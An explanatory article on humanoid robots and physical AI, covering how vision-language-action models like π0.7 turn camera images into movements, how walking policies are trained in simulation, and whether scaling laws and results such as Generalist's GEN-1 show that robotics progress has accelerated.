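# Humanoid robots and physical AI, and whether their progress has sped up

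## General-purpose robots and what a change of pace would mean

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and a roughly human layout, on legs or a wheeled base. A general-purpose robot is one that its makers intend for many different tasks, without re-engineering it for each. Most of the machines that companies now sell as general-purpose robots are humanoid, though a pair of arms on a bench can also qualify. The industry uses a wider term, physical AI, for AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world through any kind of machine. Earlier generations of these robots mostly ran programs that engineers wrote by hand, but since about 2022 researchers and companies have increasingly used large trained models to control them. This has changed how people build robots, but whether it has also changed how fast the field advances is disputed.

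The usual argument for the human shape is that people designed the physical world around their own bodies, as Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) notes, so a machine with the same layout should fit into it with fewer alterations. But the same review says that other kinds of robot are often better at material handling or repetitive assembly, and that copying the full range of human movement adds cost without guaranteeing better performance.

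### From the scripted arm to the learned controller

The familiar factory robot is an arm bolted in place. Factories have used computer-controlled arms with simple grippers for about sixty years, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Traditionally, an engineer programs the motion (go to this point, close the gripper, lift, go to that point) and the arm repeats it. If a part is a few centimetres out of place, the gripper misses it, so the factory has to bring every part to the same spot in the same orientation. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap for AI in robotics*, observe that the control methods behind such machines suit structured industrial settings but work poorly with the variety of objects in an ordinary home.

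A general-purpose robot has to work in whatever surroundings it encounters. Its policy, the function that turns what the robot senses and the instruction it is given into its next movements, must produce a different motion for each scene. Nobody has managed to write such a policy by hand except for narrow cases, so engineers train one, and the result is called a learned controller.

Engineers can train a policy through imitation learning, in which it learns from recordings of a person doing the task. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, behaviour cloning, as ordinary supervised learning, in which the policy learns to match the expert's action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead learns by trial and error to favour actions that score highly on a reward the engineers have defined. Thousands of failed attempts would wreck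 a real robot, so engineers usually use simulation training, in which the policy practises on a computer model of the robot and its environment before they move it to hardware.

Recordings for imitation learning come mostly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Companies also use teleoperation to do the work itself, which makes videos of capable robots hard to interpret. Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event in October 2024, but the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) concludes that hidden operators were almost certainly controlling them. The robots had hardware good enough to tend a bar but lacked a policy that could control it for that task.

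To get a robot to turn a sock inside out, the startup Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model, meaning it took a broadly trained model and trained it further on data from one task or one robot. According to Understanding AI, this used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, and someone had to perform every one of them. The text used to train language models, by contrast, was already on the internet. In Stanford Emerging Technology Review's comparison, developers train language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets hold about a million episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. Tokens and episodes can't be converted into each other, so the gap has no exact size.

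### Why handling objects is harder than dancing

In February 2026, humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed spins, jumps and backflips at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing. A robot's ability to do a backflip doesn't show that it can also stack a dishwasher, because the two skills require its policy to predict different things. For a dance, the policy has to predict the robot's own body, which the manufacturer knows in detail, and the floor, which "doesn't do anything," as the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI.

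A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to a grip, and picking one up can change its shape as well as its position. To teach a robot to handle them, a simulator must reproduce each object's friction, weight and stiffness, but Billard and colleagues find that physics simulators tend to fail on contact forces and deformable surfaces. Training in simulation, where a robot can cheaply make millions of attempts, therefore works much better for locomotion than for manipulation (the handling of objects). Manipulation, which makes up most of the useful work, relies more on slow, expensive recordings from real robots.

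Even so, walking is still difficult for robots, because training in simulation prepares them only for ground that resembles what the engineers simulated. In a 2026 Hindustan Times feature, Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, complains about the "blind gymnast", a robot that performs the routine it learned in simulation as if blindfolded and falls when it meets an unexpected kerb or small child.

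### A short history

Manipulation was the first of these problems that researchers took up, and they are still working on it. By 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm and hand stacking blocks. Waseda University in Tokyo built the humanoid WABOT-1 in the early 1970s, Honda unveiled the walking ASIMO in 2000 and Boston Dynamics introduced Atlas in 2013. Brooks says that hands lagged throughout this period, and that the gripper with two parallel fingers, which dates from the mid-1960s, is still the dominant form of robot hand. In 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge. According to the US defence department's report, *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), 23 teams of robots and human operators each had an hour to complete eight tasks in a mock disaster zone. Five of the eight were manipulation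 tasks, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a paper on one of the competing robots. Many machines fell over. The winner, a South Korean humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees, finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How KAIST DRC-HUBO Won DARPA Robotics Challenge*, it needed about 11 minutes to cut a hole in a wall and 13 and a half to move a plug from one socket to another. Those two jobs took more than half the run even with people guiding the robot, though a poor communications link probably made their work harder.

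The models now in dispute date from 2022 and 2023. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces them from RT-1, a small network trained on about 130,000 episodes from 13 robots of one type, through PaLM-E, which fed sensor readings into a very large language model that planned the robot's steps. RT-2 followed in 2023. Its developers took a model trained on web images and text and trained it further to output robot movements, which made it the first vision-language-action model, or VLA. In the same period, 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment. Investment and factories followed from about 2024. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, and the company's shares rose more than 400% on their first day of trading in August 2026, Hindustan Times reports.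 The market research firm IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Most come from China, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) attributes about three quarters of the units shipped in the first half of 2026 to two firms, AgiBot and Unitree.

### Level, rate and acceleration

This history supports the conclusion that robots are better and more numerous than they were, but it doesn't show that progress has sped up. The level of a measure is its value on a given date, and its pace is the change in that value between two dates divided by the time between them. Progress has sped up only if the pace was higher in a later interval than in an earlier one, so showing acceleration requires values from at least three dates.

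Sprinting robots show how easily fast progress can be mistaken for accelerating progress. Understanding AI reports that the fastest robot at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres, and that one at the 2026 games took 8.86 seconds. That is a remarkable time and an enormous improvement for one year, but it would take results from at least one more date to tell whether sprinting robots are improving faster than they used to.

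Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the scale used. A quantity that doubles every year grows by more units each year, so it accelerates in absolute terms, but its percentage growth stays constant. People who disagree about acceleration sometimes agree on how much a quantity has grown and differ only on which scale to use.

Humanoid shipments make a good worked example because there are two counts, one from TechNode and one from Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Some of the half-year figures below are calculated from published totals, growth rates and full-year forecasts.

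| Half-year | Counterpoint Research | TechNode |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 5,500 | about 5,100 |
| Second half of 2025 | about 10,600 | no figure |
| First half of 2026 | over 22,000 | about 19,100 |
| Second half of 2026 (forecast) | about 28,000 or more | about 40,900 |

Both counts show shipments nearly quadrupling in the year to mid-2026. Counterpoint's figures roughly double from one half-year to the next, but its forecast then has them growing by only about a quarter, a slowdown in both units and percentages. TechNode's forecast has them doubling again. Shipments rise in both forecasts, but whether growth in units speeds up or slows down depends on which forecast is right. Counterpoint says only that shipments will "exceed 50,000" for the year, so the slowdown may partly reflect a cautious round number.

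### Capability, paid work and production

Shipments measure how many robots companies build and send out. Two other measures matter at least as much. Capability covers which tasks robots can do in tests, how often they succeed and how quickly. Paid work covers the tasks customers pay robots to do because they want the work done. People use all three as evidence of "progress in robotics", but an increase in one does not show an increase in another.

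Production of humanoids can rise even if the robots do little paid work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Those last two shares come to roughly 4,000 machines worldwide, and the shipment counts don't measure how much work they did. The shares also depend heavily on how uses are categorized. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70% of shipments in the same six months, which is compatible with Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes much of what Counterpoint counts as entertainment or data.

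Paid work for robots can likewise grow without any improvement in their policies, if people operate the robots remotely. Hindustan Times says remote operation alone might make robots worth using for some tasks. The hardware has been capable enough for such work for a while. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Physical Intelligence staff say that teleoperated robots could already clean an entire house more than a decade ago.

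Capability can also advance faster than the other two. On August 20, 2026, the startup Generalist claimed that its latest model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. In May, a reporter for Understanding AI had watched a robot from the Chinese firm Galbot in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took around 40 seconds to drop each box into a chute and needed training for every new product. Galbot says that this training takes five minutes and that its newer installations are twice as fast.

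The series influence one another. Hindustan Times points out that the more robots AgiBot sells, the more training data those robots gather. Production today might therefore raise capability later, but this is a hypothesis and the length of the lag is unknown, so one series can't be inferred from another.

People disagree about the pace partly because they track different measures. Those most impressed by the new controllers say that robot models trained on far more data than before have raised the pace, and Hindustan Times calls the teaching of robots "enormously accelerated". Others, including Brooks, whose company builds wheeled warehouse robots, think deployment is as slow as ever, with roughly ten years between a laboratory demonstration and a robot that works unattended. A newer position is that general AI models will set the pace, by controlling robots themselves or by transforming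 how engineers train robot models. Michael raises this as a possibility in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, and *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, argues for it more strongly.

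## How a learned model controls a robot

Most of this disagreement concerns one kind of controller, which takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction, and outputs movements many times a second. A well-documented example is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence published in April 2026. It is a VLA, like RT-2, and also a robot foundation model, the wider term for a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks.

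### From camera images to movements

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to put the cup in the sink. The robots in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) have one camera facing forward, one on each wrist and, if the robot can drive around, one facing backward. Software resizes each image to 448 by 448 pixels and passes the images to the π0.7 model, along with the current position of every joint. The model can also take in up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart, so it still has a record of the cup if an arm hides it.

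"Put the cup in the sink" doesn't specify the next movement, so a second model with the same architecture splits the task into smaller instructions, such as "pick up the cup". A person can also supply these. The smaller instructions still don't specify where the gripper should close, so π0.7 can use a picture of the goal as well. An image generator with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) draws what the cameras should show once the robot has picked up the cup. This takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre chips. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, and the system requests a new picture every four seconds or whenever the smaller instruction changes.

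All of this goes into π0.7's backbone, Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, which has about 4 billion of the system's 5 billion parameters. The backbone converts images and words into long lists of numbers and combines them layer by layer, so the word "cup" affects how it processes the part of the image that shows a cup. Google had already trained it on images and text, so π0.7's developers didn't need robot recordings of every kind of cup.

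The other 860 million parameters form the action expert, a smaller network. It reads the backbone's intermediate results and outputs a sequence of 50 movements at once, called an action chunk. Each movement is a list of target positions. For two arms with six joints and a gripper each, a movement has 14 numbers and a chunk has 700.

Kadam and Parsa note that attaching an untrained action expert to the backbone and training the two together can damage what the backbone learned from images and text, because training would adjust the backbone using the expert's errors too. π0.7's developers block those adjustments, so only the expert learns from its errors. The backbone instead learns to predict a compressed, word-like code for the same movements the expert learns to produce.

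### Turning noise into a movement

Operators demonstrate the same task in different ways, so the action expert can't just output the average movement. If half the operators reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right, a network that minimises its average squared error would output the midpoint, and the gripper would hit the cup. Flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the default in leading systems, lets the network produce one of the two movements instead.

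During training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk $A$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size:

$$A_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A$$

The computer draws $\tau$ at random between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the robot's other inputs $o$ (images, joint positions and text). It has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration, which is $A - \varepsilon$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

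$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A_\tau, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \big\rVert^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the direction that the network outputs, the double bars with the exponent give the squared distance between the two directions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of $\tau$.

A simplified example uses one number instead of 700, where −1 means passing the cup on the left and +1 means passing it on the right. If the demonstration is +1, the noise is −0.5, and $\tau$ is 0.6, then the mixture is 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The correct direction is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, so a network that outputs 1.2 has a squared error of (1.5 − 1.2)² = 0.09.

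When the robot is working, the expert has no demonstration to aim at. It starts from fresh noise, then repeatedly computes a direction and adds a fraction of it to the current value. π0.7 does this five times, adding a fifth of the direction each time. The table shows these steps for a perfectly trained network that starts from a noise value of 0.5, when half the demonstrations are −1 and half are +1.

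| Step | $\tau$ | Value before | Direction | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.34 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.02 | 1.00 |

At first the value drifts towards zero, the average of the two demonstrations, because pure noise holds no information about which side to take. By the fourth step, a value of 0.34 is much more likely to have come from a +1 demonstration than from a −1, so the direction turns sharply towards +1. A start at −0.5 follows the same path with the signs reversed and ends at −1. Only a start very close to zero ends up in between. In a real chunk, the same process runs on all 700 numbers together, which is how the 50 movements end up passing the cup on the same side.

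### Delays and the fast controller underneath

Most of the robots in π0.7's tests take a new target position 50 times a second, so a 50-step chunk covers one second. The robot uses only 15 or 25 steps of each chunk before it moves on to a newer one, so the model runs about two or three times a second.

On a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds to compute a chunk of movements in its simplest configuration and up to 127 with earlier frames and goal pictures. The robot makes roughly two to seven steps of movement in that time. If it waited for the result, it would pause between chunks. If it switched abruptly to the new chunk, it might jerk, because the new chunk could pass a cup on the opposite side from the old one. π0.7 therefore uses real-time chunking, which treats the movements the robot will make during the computation as fixed and generates the rest of the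 new chunk to continue from them. Its developers train it with artificial delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that it can cope with slow responses.

The delay also limits how quickly the robot can react. By these figures, the last movement it uses from each chunk is based on an image about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds old. If someone takes the cup away, the arm can keep reaching for it for that long.

The targets still aren't motor commands. Beneath π0.7, a simple hand-written rule known as a PD controller calculates how hard each motor should turn its joint:

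$$\text{torque} = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the joint's target angle, $q$ is its actual angle and $\dot{q}$ is its speed. Engineers choose the constants $k_p$ and $k_d$. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion to prevent overshoot. This loop usually runs hundreds of times a second or faster. It uses no camera images, so if an obstacle holds the arm back, the spring term pulls harder as the target moves further away. When π0.7 outputs a gripper position instead of joint angles, other software first calculates the angles that would put the gripper there.

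Few robots carry a data-centre chip. Kadam and Parsa found that every model in their survey whose hardware had been published ran on a desktop or data-centre graphics chip or in the cloud. Smaller on-board chips appeared only where developers had split the model and put a small part on the robot. Google's Gemini Robotics is split this way, with a cloud-hosted backbone that takes under 160 milliseconds, and the whole path from camera to movement takes about 250 milliseconds. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a trial of remote computing as a product, in which customers upload their own data, fine-tune a model and run it on servers that the company manages. Nakamura's Japanese article on the service, *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (2026), reports that the company has acknowledged connection problems in some early uses.

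### What π0.7 learned from

π0.7's developers trained it on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, with one arm or two, in laboratories and in homes. They added public robot datasets, first-person video of people doing tasks and web material such as questions about images. For scale, Kadam and Parsa put the robot data for π0, the company's 2024 model, at about 10,000 hours.

The developers also kept recordings that most teams would discard, including clumsy demonstrations, failures and attempts by earlier versions of the model. To keep the policy from imitating the mistakes in them, the developers labeled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake at a given point. When the robot is working, the system always requests quality 5 and no mistakes, at a pace faster than about 85% of the recordings of that task.

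Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them, with and without labels. Adding the poorer recordings improved the model each time when labels were used, but could make it worse when they weren't. The experiment covers only one laundry task and comes from the company's own laboratory, but the result matters for the cost of data because a robot produces failed attempts without human demonstrations.

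### Other ways to build the controller

The main alternatives differ from π0.7 mostly in what the model has learned before it trains on robot data. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that VLAs start from the wrong kind of model, one trained on still images and captions. Such data can teach a network which object is the cup, but it holds little information about how things move. They say a VLA is able to carry a can to a picture of a celebrity who isn't in its robot data, because this only combines a familiar movement with web knowledge, but it can't untie a shoelace unless someone has recorded a robot doing so.

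Their own system, Nvidia's DreamZero, is a world-action model: it predicts how the scene will change together with the actions to take. It has 14 billion parameters and starts from Wan2.1, a model that generates video from a still image, as *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) explains. For the cup, DreamZero generates a short video of the arm lifting it along with the movements that would produce that video. Mathematically, this splits into two problems:

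$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{inputs}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{inputs}) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{video}, \text{inputs})$$

The first factor is video prediction, which Wan2.1 has already learned from the web. The second is inverse dynamics, which means finding the movements that lead from one frame to the next. DreamZero handles both with a single network, using flow matching with a direction $v_\theta$ that covers video and actions together. After each chunk, it replaces the predicted frames with real ones from the cameras so that prediction errors don't build up.

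Generating video takes far more computation than generating 700 numbers. DreamZero would have needed more than five seconds per chunk, but engineering work made it 38 times faster, and it now produces about seven chunks a second. In Nvidia's own tests with unfamiliar tasks and places, it made more than twice as much progress on average as leading VLAs. That comparison dates from February 2026, two months before π0.7 appeared.

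Developers can also use video prediction without generating a full video each time. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes designs that feed a video model's internal features to the part that generates the robot's actions, and others that predict future frames only during training. But Kadam and Parsa, citing the developers of another world-action model, say video models are worse than vision-language models at following and reasoning about language.

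π0.7 already borrows from this approach. With a goal picture among its inputs, it has to find the movements that connect the current image to the desired one, which is again inverse dynamics. Its developers found that this made training much faster, so they supplied goal pictures in only a quarter of the training examples to keep the model able to work without them.

The startup Generalist rejects both starting points. Generalist (2026) says it trained about 99% of the parameters of its model GEN-1 from scratch, on more than half a million hours of "physical interaction data". The company, which says it co-invented VLAs, calls vision-language training a "crutch" for developers who lack enough data from robotics itself. It expects training from scratch to work better once there is enough data and computation, but it reports no experiment that trains the same model both ways. It also doesn't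 define physical interaction data, so its half a million hours isn't directly comparable with π0's 10,000.

Kadam and Parsa report that in tests on π0.5, the predecessor of π0.6 and π0.7, training on web data alongside robot data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings. Its effect on overall success wasn't statistically significant. This fits Generalist's view that robot data matters most, but it suggests that a model trained from scratch has to get its knowledge of unusual objects from somewhere else. The tests don't settle how much web data contributes, because even the versions without the extra web data started from a model trained on images and text.

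Other designs pair a slow reasoning model with a fast one for movement. In Nvidia's humanoid model GR00T N1, a vision-language model runs 10 times a second and passes a summary of the scene, as a list of numbers, to a smaller network that outputs actions 120 times a second. Nvidia trains the two together. Some other systems train the parts separately and connect them with plain words. In π0.7, for example, the high-level model outputs instructions such as "pick up the cup", which people can read and correct. Ai and colleagues coach π0.7 aloud through an unfamiliar task, then train the high-level model on their instructions, without recording any new movements. Ye and colleagues object that such layered systems work only if the lower part already has the necessary skills, and that errors in one layer add to errors in the next. The slow part can also be a much larger general AI model, which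 is central to the view that such models will determine how fast robots improve.

### Walking and acrobatics

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on fixed arms and on arms with a wheeled base, all with two-finger grippers. The model does not keep a robot upright. A humanoid on legs must balance while it reaches, because stretching out an arm shifts its weight. Engineers usually train a separate policy, called the whole-body controller, to do this, using reinforcement learning in simulation.

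Engineers run thousands of simulated copies of the robot at once. In each copy, the policy receives the joint angles, the tilt of the body and a command such as a walking speed. It outputs target angles for a PD controller like the one π0.7 uses. The reward rises when the robot follows the command and falls when it tips over, wastes energy or moves jerkily. For a dance or a backflip, engineers replace the command with motion capture (a recording of a person's movements), adapted to the robot's proportions, and reward the policy for matching each pose. One such controller, SONIC, learned from 700 hours of motion capture and needed about 21,000 hours of graphics-chip time, according to Kadam and Parsa. It has at most 42 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as π0.7.

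A policy trained in only one version of a simulation would probably fail on the real robot, because the simulated motors and floor never exactly match the real ones. Engineers therefore randomise the simulation, running many copies with different floor friction, body weight, motor strength and sensor delay. Many of the simulated robots also get shoved at unpredictable moments. The policy has to keep the robot upright in every copy. If real conditions are within the ranges the engineers chose, the policy often works on the real robot with no further training.

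Randomisation suits walking because engineers need to vary only a fairly short list of important properties of the robot and the floor that they can't measure exactly. The policy can walk using only joint and tilt sensors, whose readings are much easier to simulate than camera images. It can also usually recover from small errors, such as a foot landing a centimetre off, by correcting for them with the next step.

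Handling objects is harder in each of these respects. A short list of numbers can't describe all the ways a tea towel can fold. The policy also needs camera images, so the simulated kitchen has to look like a real one as well as behave like one. A gripper that closes a centimetre too far to the left may knock a cup over, and the robot may be unable to correct the mistake. Engineers must also build new simulated objects and a new reward for each kind of task, whereas a single reward for matching poses covers walking, dancing and backflips.

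To put a cup in the sink, a legged humanoid needs both kinds of policy. Usually a VLA outputs a description of the intended motion, and the whole-body controller carries it out while keeping the robot balanced. Kadam and Parsa describe one such system, WholeBodyVLA, which averaged 78% success on an AgiBot humanoid, compared with 64% for a conventional design with separate modules. A few research teams have instead trained a single network to control all the joints directly from instructions. This is attractive because the robot's movements can be limited by what the VLA can send to the controller. If the VLA can only request a walking speed and a hand position, it can't control how the robot uses its knees or waist.

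### Improving from the robot's own attempts

In imitation learning, a policy learns only what its demonstrators did, including their speed, and people are often slow when they operate a robot by remote control. The policy also ends up in situations that the demonstrators never encountered. For example, a robot that drops a cup may have few examples of picking one up off the floor. To overcome these limits, developers increasingly let the robot practise and train the policy on the results.

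Physical Intelligence did this with a model called π*0.6. The company trained a second network to predict how well an attempt was going, then labelled each movement by how much better or worse things went than predicted. The policy learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and moments when an expert took over, with these labels among its inputs. The company then prompted it to produce better-than-expected movements. Kadam and Parsa report that this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso. Each version of π*0.6 specialised in one task, and the company later trained another model, π0.7, on recordings of their attempts. In the company's tests, π0.7 matched the specialised versions on all of those tasks and was faster at folding varied laundry and building boxes.

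Practice on real robots is labor-intensive, since someone has to reset the scene after each attempt and watch for trouble. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work with a learned simulator, a video model that predicts what the cameras would show after a given movement. They chose tasks that conventional simulators handle badly, such as opening a book, scooping nuts and wiping a whiteboard with a tissue. The video model was also poor at first, because it had trained mostly on successful demonstrations and tended to predict success whatever the robot did. Guo and colleagues corrected it with recordings of the robot's real attempts, including the failures, and then used it to generate many more attempts. Another model identified the successful ones, and the policy, π0.5, trained on them. Its success rate on the real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points. They attribute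 an improvement of 11.6% to the generated attempts, so most of the gain came from the real ones.

If every new task needs its own round of practice, robots will improve slowly however well the method works. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (November 2026) tests whether practice on some tasks also improves others. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues started with the model π0.5 and trained it to pick up objects in simulated homes. They used between 1 and 144 tasks, each combining one object with one scene, on which the model initially succeeded about 30% of the time. In each of ten rounds, the simulated robot attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 28,800 attempts with the largest set. The researchers then tested the model on new scenes with familiar objects and on six objects it had never practised with.

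They compared three ways to learn from the attempts. The simplest keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate them. The other two train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the robot can expect if it makes a particular movement and then carries on as usual:

$$Q(s, a, c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, c)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action chunk, $c$ the task and $R$ the reward at each later moment $t$. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One critic-based method leaves π0.5 unchanged and uses it to generate 32 candidate chunks from different random noise. The robot then executes the chunk with the highest score. The other method, OGPO, adjusts the policy so that its steps from noise to movement produce higher-scoring chunks.

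All three methods improved performance on the practised tasks, but the two with a critic improved it much more. With several training tasks, OGPO's success rate was 43 to 50 percentage points higher than simple imitation's, and choosing among 32 candidates gave a rate 15 to 21 points higher. Practising a single task often made the policy worse at picking up other objects. With more training tasks, the methods with a critic instead outperformed the original policy, by up to 58 points in new scenes and 39 points on new objects.

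The variety of objects mattered more than the variety of scenes. Practising with one object in 16 scenes barely helped with new objects, while practising with many objects helped with both new objects and new scenes. The new objects also had to resemble the old ones for practice to help. OGPO became much better at picking up forks and knives once spatulas, which need a similar grip, were added to the training set. It succeeded with wine bottles only 12% of the time even after practice on all 144 tasks, a much lower rate than that of the policy it started from. The method that left the policy unchanged succeeded 44% of the time.

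Korniak and colleagues ran all these experiments in simulation, and the main ones involved only grasping and lifting. These are among the easier manipulation tasks to simulate, so gains this large may not carry over to real robots or to handling cloth. In a second simulated test with much more varied tasks, practice produced no comparable gains on unpractised tasks, and the methods differed mainly in how much of its earlier ability the policy lost.

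## The case that robot models have raised the pace

To teach a robot a new task, a team used to start almost from scratch, writing a new program or training a new policy on its own recordings. People who think robot models have raised the pace argue that developers now train one large model and adapt it to each task with a little extra data. The model's errors shrink predictably as the training data grows. Much of that data can come from people handling objects without a robot, so developers depend far less on teleoperation.

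The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, a leader from late November 2026, takes this view, though it concedes that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. The full text, published in Spanish by Infobae as *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), attributes the fast progress to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the amount of data, model size or computation. It credits these laws with taking AI from struggling to count to the frontier of mathematics in four years, and argues that robotics is starting to benefit from them too. Most of the evidence that such laws hold for robots comes from companies that build robot models. The leader also points to falling robot prices.

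### GEN-0 and its scaling law

In November 2025, Generalist announced GEN-0, which it had trained on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company said in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week and that robotics was "no longer limited by data".

To find out how much the data helped, Generalist pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of it (pretraining is the first, broad stage of training). It then fine-tuned every copy on the same 16 sets of tasks, which included building Lego and packing fast food, and compared the movements each copy predicted with recordings it hadn't trained on. Copies with more pretraining made smaller errors on all 16 sets. Generalist describes the relationship with a power law, which can be written as

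$$L = a\,D^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $D$ is the amount of pretraining data, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. When the data grows from $D_1$ to $D_2$, the constant $a$ cancels out:

$$\frac{L_2}{L_1} = \left(\frac{D_2}{D_1}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

The text of Generalist's post gives no value for $\alpha$, so this example uses 0.1. Each doubling of the data then multiplies the error by $2^{-0.1}$, or 0.933, a cut of 6.7%. The cut is the same from 1,000 hours to 2,000 as from one million to two. The company calls progress predictable because this regularity lets it measure the error on small datasets and estimate how much data a customer's task will need. But halving the error would take $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much data.

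Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots. Versions of its model with more pretraining succeeded more often, even when the company fine-tuned them on only 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from combining full pretraining with more than 550 hours of task data.

The post adds two qualifications. First, a model with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six and seven billion continued to improve. Second, the quality and variety of the data mattered more than its volume. When Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and collection methods, the best gave about 4% less error on dexterous tasks than the worst. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, getting the same gain from volume alone would take about 50% more data.

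### Why more data can't explain GEN-1 by itself

The strongest single result for this side is GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026. Generalist pretrained it on half a million hours of data from low-cost devices that people wear while they work. The company says each of the results below required only about an hour of data from the robot itself.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
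|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 is also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0. If an hour of recordings is enough for most new tasks, adding a task no longer requires a new engineering project, which is probably the most direct reason to think the pace has risen. Physical Intelligence's sock task needed about eight hours of recordings, though that task may well be harder.

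All of these figures come from Generalist's own tests, and The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes them to the company throughout. The headline averages of 64% and 19% match the three tasks in the table, so they seem to cover only those. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it attempted don't reach 99%. It also shows unbroken runs, such as 86 T-shirts folded in a row, but a robot that succeeds 96.6% of the time has a 5% chance of managing that, so the run of more than 200 vacuums is better evidence.

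With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours of data multiplies the prediction error by $(500{,}000/270{,}000)^{-0.1}$, or 0.94. The extra data would therefore cut prediction error by about 6%, whereas the failure rate on the three tasks fell from 36% to 1%.

Small errors can add up over a long task, but not enough to explain the gap. Suppose a task has 20 critical steps and the robot fails if any of them goes wrong. A success rate of 64% then means each step fails about 2.2% of the time. If that failure rate fell by 6%, in line with the prediction error, the success rate would rise only to about 66%. Reaching 99% would require a failure rate of 0.05% per step, more than 40 times lower.

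Most of GEN-1's gain must therefore have come from something else. Generalist cites better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and changes to how the model runs, and it calls GEN-1 a "system" rather than just a model. The company changed several things at once, so its results can't show how much each contributed. It compares the step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when language models became useful enough to sell for some tasks.

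### Better training on limited data

If training methods account for so much, developers might do better to improve them than to collect more data. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) argues that developers should also work on how much a model learns from each recording, because even very large robot datasets cover only a small part of what a robot may encounter. The paper's model, VLAct, was trained only on public data, using 16 graphics chips.

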